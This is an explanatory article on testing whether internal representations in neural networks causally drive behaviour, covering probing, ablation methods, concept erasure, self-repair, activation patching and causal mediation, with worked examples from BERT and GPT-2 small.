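# Testing whether internal representations in deep networks causally drive behaviour

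## What does it mean for a network's internal representation to drive its behaviour?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many successive calculations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, can often tell from the intermediate values whether a noun is singular, how many objects an image contains, or who is speaking in a recording. But a fact can be readable from these values and still have no effect on what the network does. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the values and observe the output, or change the data the network learned from.

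### Inside a network

A network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's results as its input. The values the network computes while processing an input are its activations. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and each position in the list is a neuron. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on many examples, measuring its errors and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

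Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel that every part of the network reads from and writes to. Each layer adds to the stream, so the vector after a layer is the vector before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between tokens by scoring how relevant other tokens are to the current one and adding in a mixture weighted by those scores. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. A final step turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for each possible output token, and the logits into probabilities.

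Single neurons are often poor units of study because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look at directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron, and the reading along it is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If two neurons have activations (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers hope that one such reading tracks one concept even where no single neuron does. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

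A component is a part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a direction. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that neurons and heads are already defined by the network's architecture, whereas finding a direction that matters requires an extra tool, such as a trained classifier, which introduces its own errors.

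### Content and carrier

BERT, an early transformer, fills in missing words. Given "The man with the children … at us", it should assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave", since the subject is the man, not the children. One possible explanation is that some activation inside BERT represents the subject as singular. Harding (2023) gives this example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The explanation involves both a carrier and its content, which need to be distinguished. The carrier (philosophers say "vehicle") is the activation itself, a list of numbers. The content is what the list stands for, here that the subject is singular. Later layers only multiply and add the numbers, so the content can affect BERT's output only through the carrier.

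The same vector may carry more than one content, such as the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. But a single vector carries no information on its own. Harding compares it to a message, which is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and a decoding scheme requires the whole range of activations the network produces across inputs.

In machine learning, "representation" often just means "intermediate activation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) accept this looser usage for some purposes and explain what it misses. If carrying information were enough to make something a representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture all at once.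 Misrepresentation would also be impossible. Yet someone wearing glasses that flip the visual field misrepresents where objects are, reaching left for an object on the right, even though their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

Harding asks for more, and sets three conditions on an activation's representing a property:

- Information: the activation carries information about the property.
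- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding takes these conditions from philosophers of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not a finished definition. The misrepresentation condition lets us explain a network's mistakes by what it represents incorrectly. Suppose BERT marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone proposes that it did so because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation requires a state that can have the content "verb" even when the word is a noun.

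Philosophers disagree on the exact list of conditions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Robust behaviour is insensitive to small changes in circumstances, but it need not be successful. A traveller who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, even though it is still a map. Harding's test for use looks for a drop in task performance, so a state that the network consistently uses badly could fail it.

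A street map can soak up spilled milk, but the streets printed on it have nothing to do with that effect. Similarly, an activation can affect a network's output through its magnitude alone, regardless of what it represents. Saying that a representation drives behaviour is a stronger claim. It means that changing the activation changes the behaviour in the way the represented content would lead us to expect.

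### What a probe can show

The standard tool for testing the information condition is the probe, a small classifier. To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher labels sentences as singular or plural, runs the network on each, and records the activations at a chosen place. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each label from the activations alone, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and tests it on new sentences.

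A good score does establish something. The information that an activation h carries about a property Z is their mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than that remaining uncertainty. So a low error guarantees that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information.

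Being able to decode information from a network does not guarantee that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with a powerful enough decoder might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word just because the letters disturbed the water. Similarly, a network's early layers affect its later ones, and some of what a probe detects may be side effects of earlier activity that the network does not use.

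A probe's success doesn't always show that the network encodes the property being probed. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may really be recognising individual words and getting the category from them. A very flexible probe may also learn arbitrary patterns instead of reading out something the network has encoded. A common check, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from the real one. A large gap suggests that the probe's success is not just due to its own capacity to memorise, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

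In practice, information that can be read from a network does not always drive its behaviour. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had just output a wrong one. The last step may have used this information and something else may have outweighed it, but the information did not decide the answer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the relation between a concept and its parent category was linearly readable in all four models, so probing alone would have suggested much the same conclusion about each. Yet changing the directions involved had a fairly strong effect on word predictions in two Llama models and often had little effect in Qwen3 14B.

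A representation can also affect behaviour when probes decode little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes found little about the count in the parts of the network's state that correspond to the objects, yet swapping those parts between images changed the answer. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a state doesn't affect behaviour. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the parts corresponding to the objects, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

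### Causation as what changes under intervention

Experiments that go beyond probing rest on a view of causation associated with the philosopher James Woodward, in which X causes Y if some possible change to X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why observation is not enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. Similarly, a probe only observes a representation, and testing whether the representation causes behaviour requires setting its value.

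Setting X and seeing Y change shows that X causes Y only if the change in Y came through X. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug, for example, may see them recover because being treated cheers them up. Woodward therefore requires an intervention on X to fully determine X's value and to affect Y only through X. The intervention must also not result from anything that affects Y by another route, and it must not change Y's other causes except through X.

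The requirement to control X is easy to meet in neural networks, because a few lines of code can overwrite any activation, cutting it off from whatever normally produces it. Brains can't be manipulated with anything like this precision. It is much harder to ensure that the intervention affects behaviour only through X, at least when X is what an activation represents and not just the vector itself. In the earlier example of the man and the children, a researcher edits BERT's activation to erase the number of the nouns, and BERT then rates "waves" and "wave" about equally. But the edit may also have scrambled the grammatical structure that the same vector carried, and that alone could explain the result. Harding therefore requires an intervention to leave information about other properties unchanged. No experiment can check every other property, so in practice interventions meet this requirement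 to varying degrees.

Researchers put a number on the result by comparing two runs. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component z, on input x, as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value that the component takes by itself, and "do" marks a value set from outside. A common choice of m is the logit difference, the score for one answer minus the score for another. If the score for "waves" exceeds that for "wave" by 3 points normally and by 0.5 after the change, the effect is 2.5 points.

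### Necessary and sufficient, in this context

A component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour only relative to a context, which consists of the task, the inputs, the value that replaces the original one, and the condition of everything else in the network. It is necessary if removing its contribution, while the rest of the network still runs, makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if setting it to the value it has when the behaviour occurs makes the behaviour appear in a run where it otherwise would not. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, requiring the behaviour to occur when only the component is active. However, their test copies one activation into an otherwise complete run, so passing it shows only that the component is enough when the rest of the network is running too.

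Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. Suppose two attention heads each signal a singular subject, and a later layer produces "waves" if it receives either signal. Switching on one head's signal in a plural sentence produces "waves", so that head is sufficient. Removing the same head in a singular sentence changes nothing, because the other head still signals, so it isn't necessary. If the later layer instead requires both signals, removing either head in a singular sentence prevents "waves", so each is necessary. Switching on only one in a plural sentence then has no effect, so neither is sufficient.

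A network could plausibly contain a spare mechanism. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers deactivated many attention heads in trained language models with little effect on important kinds of performance. If removing a state doesn't change the output, the network may never have used that state, or it may have had another way of getting the same result.

### Two counterfactual questions

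Everything so far concerns what the network would do if an internal state were different during a single run. The experimenter changes an activation and leaves the weights fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its evaluations on this kind of change. It sets components to the values they would have taken on a different input, such as the same multiple-choice question with its answers in another order.

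One can also ask what the network would do with the same input if it had learned from different data. The most direct test, as Barez and colleagues note, is to remove or reweight some training examples, retrain the network and compare outputs. Retraining takes far more compute than editing an activation, and it is less local, since changing the training data can shift every weight and therefore every activation.

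Answering one question does not answer the other. If overwriting a certain direction reverses BERT's choice between "waves" and "wave", the edit has located something the trained network relies on, but it doesn't show which training sentences led to that reliance. Now suppose that a second BERT, trained without any sentences in which another noun comes between subject and verb, gets the example wrong. Those sentences mattered, but the comparison doesn't show which state in the original network produces the right answer, or whether a single state does. The philosopher Fred Dretske connected the two questions by arguing that what a state means depends on how the system came to learn it. If he is right, editing a finished network could not by itself settle what its states are about.

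## What does removing a representation show?

Researchers test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by ablation: they remove the component's contribution while the network is running and measure how the output changes. This can underestimate the component's importance if the rest of the network makes up for the loss, or overestimate it if the removal disrupts the network in other ways.

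### Running an ablation

Suppose we suspect that one attention head in BERT supplies the information that a subject is singular. An ablation then goes as follows:

1. Collect sentences with singular subjects and choose a measure of the output, such as the logit of "waves" minus the logit of "wave".
2. Run the intact network on each sentence and record the measure.
3. Run it again on the same sentence, but overwrite the head's output with a replacement value.
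4. Let all later layers process the altered state, with their weights unchanged.
5. Record the measure again and average the difference over the sentences.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a control, a change that disturbs the network about as much but has nothing to do with the suspected information.

The later layers recompute their activations in step 4, so the difference includes every consequence of the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls this the total effect. If researchers instead hold all later components at their values from the intact run, they get the direct effect, which is only what the head adds directly to the output score through the residual stream.

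### Choosing a replacement value

A network can't run with a gap in it, so removing a component means giving it some other value. Four choices are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It assumes that zero is neutral, but for a neuron whose activation is usually near 5, zero is an extreme value.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs. It keeps whatever those inputs have in common. It also assumes that the average is an ordinary state, which is false if the component has two typical values and the average falls between them.
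- Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, picked at random. This is activation patching with a random source. The network really does produce such values, but they carry information about the wrong input.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage to the task.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these to separate two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which leads later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or leaves them with a contradictory mixture. The optimal constant is

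a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X; A = a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the intact network's output on a random input X from the task, M(X; A = a) is its output with component A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are.

None of the four replacement values depends on the current input, so all of them delete everything the component carried about it. Any difference in damage between them must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared them in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and Mary hands something over, so that the right next word is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So at least two thirds of the damage from mean ablation, and almost nine tenths of that from zero ablation, came from spoofing.

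Zero ablation can also push later components into states unlike any they normally have. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts a model down to the parts one task needs, had to keep more components to preserve performance when it used zero ablation. Optimal ablation could instead understate a component's importance. If nearly every input in a task requires the same response, the best constant may produce that response by itself.

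### Removing a single direction

Replacing a whole head or layer also removes everything else it carries. If a concept lies along one direction d, with length 1, an experimenter can subtract only the part of the activation h that points that way:

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

In the earlier example, h was (3, 1), d was (0.6, 0.8) and the reading was 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose reading along d is zero. The part of h at right angles to d stays the same. This is zero ablation applied to a direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the mean ablation version, h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d)d, where μ is the average activation, so the reading takes its average value on every input.

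### Erasing a concept

A concept with many values, such as part of speech, is rarely encoded along a single direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed such concepts from BERT with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe to predict the part of speech, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes trained on what remained until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

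Elazar and colleagues tested BERT with the word itself visible in the input, and it originally identified the word 94.12% of the time. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut this to 61.92%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.65%, so most of the loss depended on which directions they removed. They then gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the prediction layer, and accuracy recovered to 97.26%. This shows that the labels are enough to make up for the loss, though the erasure may also have removed other information.

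Phrase boundaries gave a different result. A probe on the final layer predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when this information was erased, the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. The model therefore did not need the information in its final layer, although earlier layers may have used it.

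However, INLP can remove much more than the property it targets. To erase grammatical relations, such as subject and object, it removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors. Accuracy fell to 7.05%, but removing random directions also lowered it to 12.31%. With so few directions left, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from losing grammatical information.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more economical method with the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The formula is

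r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

LEACE subtracts the mean μ from a representation x and rescales the result with W so that all directions have equal variance. It then uses P to pick out the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the rescaling with W⁺, and subtracts that part from the original x. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with both methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each change, which started at 94.12 per cent.

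| Property | INLP erasure | Random control for INLP | LEACE erasure | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the real ones in two of the three cases, whereas with LEACE, removing the real directions always did more harm. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. Erasing coarse part of speech caused a drop of 21 points with INLP and only 4 with LEACE.

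Results for larger models also depend on the erasure method. *LEACE* reports erasing information about part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone (2.90). A researcher using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

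The random control in these experiments is imperfect because it matches the number of directions removed but not how far the activations move. Directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry much more of the variation in the vector than random ones do. If so, removing them also disturbs the activations more.

LEACE does not guarantee the removal of nonlinear information. Suppose that along some direction singular subjects give readings of −1 or +1 equally often, while plural subjects always give 0. The two averages are equal, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the reading separates the groups perfectly, and a network's later layers could do something similar because they are nonlinear. Methods such as the one in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also target nonlinear information, and researchers test them by checking whether newly trained classifiers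 can still recover the concept. But *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without also destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

Some concepts also have no "absent" value. A patient's description can leave out a symptom, but changing a person's occupation replaces one value with another. For this reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to its disease-detection data.

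### When other components make up the loss

A very small network shows how ablation can hide a component's contribution. It has one input, s, and two components:

A = s, B = max(0, s − A), y = A + 0.8B.

When s = 1, A is 1, B is 0, and the output y is 1, all of it from A. Setting A to zero raises B to 1, so the output falls only to 0.8. Setting B to zero leaves the output at 1, and setting both to zero reduces it to 0. An experimenter who ablated one component at a time would credit A with a fifth of the output and B with none of it.

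McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each of the other layers added to the logit of the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after they ablated an earlier one. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

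Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

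Perhaps 30% of this repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream vector by a factor that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the network divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. In the task with Mary and John, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference, is 2.57 and changes by only 0.28 when all three heads are removed. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

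Gong and colleagues also prove that no measurement of a single component in the intact network can distinguish a fully inactive backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, with and without the main heads present, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are absent. In the small network above, B's effect grows from 0 to 0.8. In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. The method no longer found the backups when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

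Some self-repair works differently from B. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later components already oppose the signal in the intact network, and that ablation reduces this opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and weakened the main true-or-false signal in steps instead of deleting it at once. A backup that switched on only when needed would stay flat and then jump. But 68 of the 81 later directions tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it.

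The difference affects how we should interpret a small ablation effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3, which accurately reflects the head's net contribution. In the small network, by contrast, A was supplying everything, and ablation understated its contribution.

Both patterns seem to occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers remove ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another, the backup response grows while the suppression by other heads falls towards zero. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other on ordinary text, without ablation, in five of seven model families. GPT-2 lacks that pattern even though it has backup heads, so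 cancellation between neighbours can't explain all self-repair. The 81 directions don't settle the question either, because Ahmad and colleagues chose them for weights that already favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

A null result from ablation therefore supports only the conclusion that, on these inputs and with this replacement value, the rest of the network can produce the behaviour without the component. It doesn't show that the component contributed nothing when it was present. To test that, researchers can hold later components at their intact values or remove several components together. In the small network, zeroing A while holding B at 0 gives an output of 0. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of compute, though, because even GPT-2 small has 144 heads and over 10,000 pairs of them. For an erased concept, a null result supports an even narrower conclusion, because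 it applies only to the layer tested and the kind of information the method removes.

### When any disturbance would do the same damage

The opposite error is to attribute damage to the loss of a particular component when any change of the same size would have caused it. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with another kind of processing block, called Mamba. Replacing a block's output with its average is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream. As a control, they added a vector with the same numbers in shuffled order. If the original vector is (3, −1, 0), the control might be (0, 3, −1). The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

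The real and shuffled changes were both tested on 50,000 images. In the smallest model, the most damaging block to remove was an attention block, whose removal lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. An ordinary analysis would have ranked that block as the most important in the network, even though the shuffled change at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Averaged over all twelve blocks, the effects of the real and shuffled changes differed by less than 0.05 points, so the ablations mostly measured how sensitive the network is at each position.

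In DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the control can detect a difference when one exists. But removing a single MambaVision block does only 0.34 points of damage on average, which leaves little room for a difference between the two ablations. As a share of the total damage, the part that depended on content was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T, another attention-only model, but far smaller than in DeiT-Small.

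Removing all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.58 points, nearly seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Applying shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by at most 7.81 points. So what the blocks compute matters, but the network can do without any one of them. The single-block tests had combined both errors, since redundancy hid what each block contributed and most of the remaining damage came from sensitivity to disturbance.

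A shuffled control can be too disruptive. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it lowered performance by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, probably because shuffling puts large values where the network normally has small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries, which leaves each entry's size unchanged, and got much the same result for MambaVision.

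When ablating a component damages a behaviour clearly more than a matched control does, researchers can conclude that the behaviour depends on what the component carried, at least on the inputs tested. They can't yet say what it carried, because the ablation may have removed more than the representation they were targeting.

One way to narrow this down is to check which predictions get worse. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) trained classifiers on images that combined a shape, a layout and an edge style, then erased one concept at a time. If a classifier uses "horizontal", erasing it should reduce predictions to chance for horizontal images without changing those for other images. The other concepts remained readable after the erasure, but the predictions did not change as required. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that better tools for analysing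 internal states might resolve this mismatch, as theirs removed only linear information. Even if erasure affected only the expected predictions, that would show only that the network needs the information, not that a different value in the same place would lead to a correspondingly different answer.

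## What does copying an internal state between inputs show?

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. This tests whether a different value leads to a matching change in the answer, which ablation does not test.

### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts. A language model should continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Call the first the intact input and the second the altered input. Three runs test whether a component carries the identity of the landmark:

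1. Run the network on the intact input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the altered input and record the output.
3. Run it on the altered input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. Here the altered input is the base input, because its run is the one that changes, and the intact input is the source input. The usual score is the share of the logit difference that the patch recovers:

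recovery = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_intact − LD_altered),

where LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If LD is 4 on the intact input, −2 on the altered one and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for "Paris".

The choice of inputs limits what patching can detect, because copying a component's activation has no effect if it is the same on both inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Copying from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while copying from an Italian translation finds those that respond to the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't find a component that signals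 that the answer is a country, because both prompts call for a country and the component behaves the same way on each.

Researchers often start by patching the whole residual stream at one layer and token, then move on to single heads, MLPs or neurons. A large effect at a coarse location can be trivial. For example, the network computes its prediction from the last token's final vector alone, so copying that vector always gives full recovery. Copying a whole activation also carries over everything that differs between the two inputs, so some later methods patch only a learned subspace.

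### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above restores an intact activation in an altered run. Researchers can also copy an activation from the altered run into the intact one to see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer in the altered run, and noising tests whether it is necessary for that answer in the intact run.

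Suppose two components, a and b, are both 1 on the intact input and both 0 on the altered one. The output y is then 1 on the intact input and 0 on the altered one under each of these rules:

| Rule | y after restoring a alone | y after corrupting a alone |
|---|---|---|
| y = a OR b | 1 (full recovery) | 1 (no change) |
| y = a AND b | 0 (no recovery) | 0 (full loss) |
| y = (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

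As in the earlier example of two heads that signal a singular subject, a is sufficient but not necessary under OR, and necessary but not sufficient under AND. The two directions of copying agree only when the contributions are additive. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour test them only by corrupting them, so these methods have trouble with OR.

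Restoring a late component can also recover the behaviour while the earlier components it depends on remain altered. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone recovers "Prize", because its stored activation already reflects the intact head and both intact words. Restoring the head alone does not recover "Prize", so this test misses the head, whereas corrupting each component in turn reveals both the head and the neuron.

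### Direct, indirect and interaction effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. They gave language models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". In their example, the ratio was 0.14, and replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 13.1. They report the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

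Replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt while holding a neuron at its "nurse" value measures the direct effect, which is the input's influence that bypasses the neuron. Leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting only the neuron to its "man" value measures the indirect effect. In ablation studies, a head's "direct effect" instead means what the head itself adds to the output score.

These effects are easier to compare as plain differences. Let Y(x, m) be the output score when the network runs on input x with the component set to m. The intact input and its activation are x and m, and the altered ones are x′ and m′. Then:

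- Total effect: Y(x, m) − Y(x′, m′)
- Direct effect: Y(x, m′) − Y(x′, m′)
- Indirect effect, by restoring: Y(x′, m) − Y(x′, m′)
- Indirect effect, by corrupting: Y(x, m) − Y(x, m′)

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the indirect effect from corrupting a component, which is the usual patching estimate, equals the indirect effect from restoring it plus an interaction term. That term measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The total effect is the direct effect, plus the indirect effect from restoring, plus the interaction. For component a, this gives 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 in the OR case and 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 in the AND case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the corrupting version the natural indirect effect, a name Judea Pearl originally gave to the restoring version.

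They also derive what the size of the interaction depends on:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the difference in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the difference in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. A transformer always has such a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. H̄ is the average of the output score's second derivatives between the two states. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers respond linearly over that range. It also tends to be small when the two inputs are very similar. This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect even though the network is nonlinear.

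### The indirect-object circuit

The standard test case for these methods is indirect object identification, the earlier task with Mary and John ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"). On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them.

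They needed a more selective method than ordinary patching, which lets a changed head influence everything after it. Ordinary patching therefore can't show whether a head acts on the output itself or through another head. Their method, path patching, changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and store both sets of activations.
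2. Run the original sentence with the sender set to its value from the new sentence. Hold every other head at its original value, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would compute from these inputs.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues began with the output as the receiver and worked backwards, looking for the heads that fed each group they had found. The main groups, in the order in which they act, are:

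- Duplicate token heads and induction heads respond to the second "Mary" and signal that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here Mary) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
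- Negative name mover heads push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence.

The circuit also includes the backup heads described earlier, known as backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues also used patching to study what the S-inhibition heads pass on, replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences. When the other sentence had John giving the drink, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "Mary" about as strongly as it had preferred "John". When the other sentence had different names in the same arrangement, the difference fell only to 2.45. When it still had Mary giving the drink but listed John first, the difference fell to −0.99. The heads therefore pass on both which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

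The circuit also led to a prediction. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, an extra sentence that repeats the correct name should cause errors. Adding such a sentence raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned the giver instead, the rate was 0.4%.

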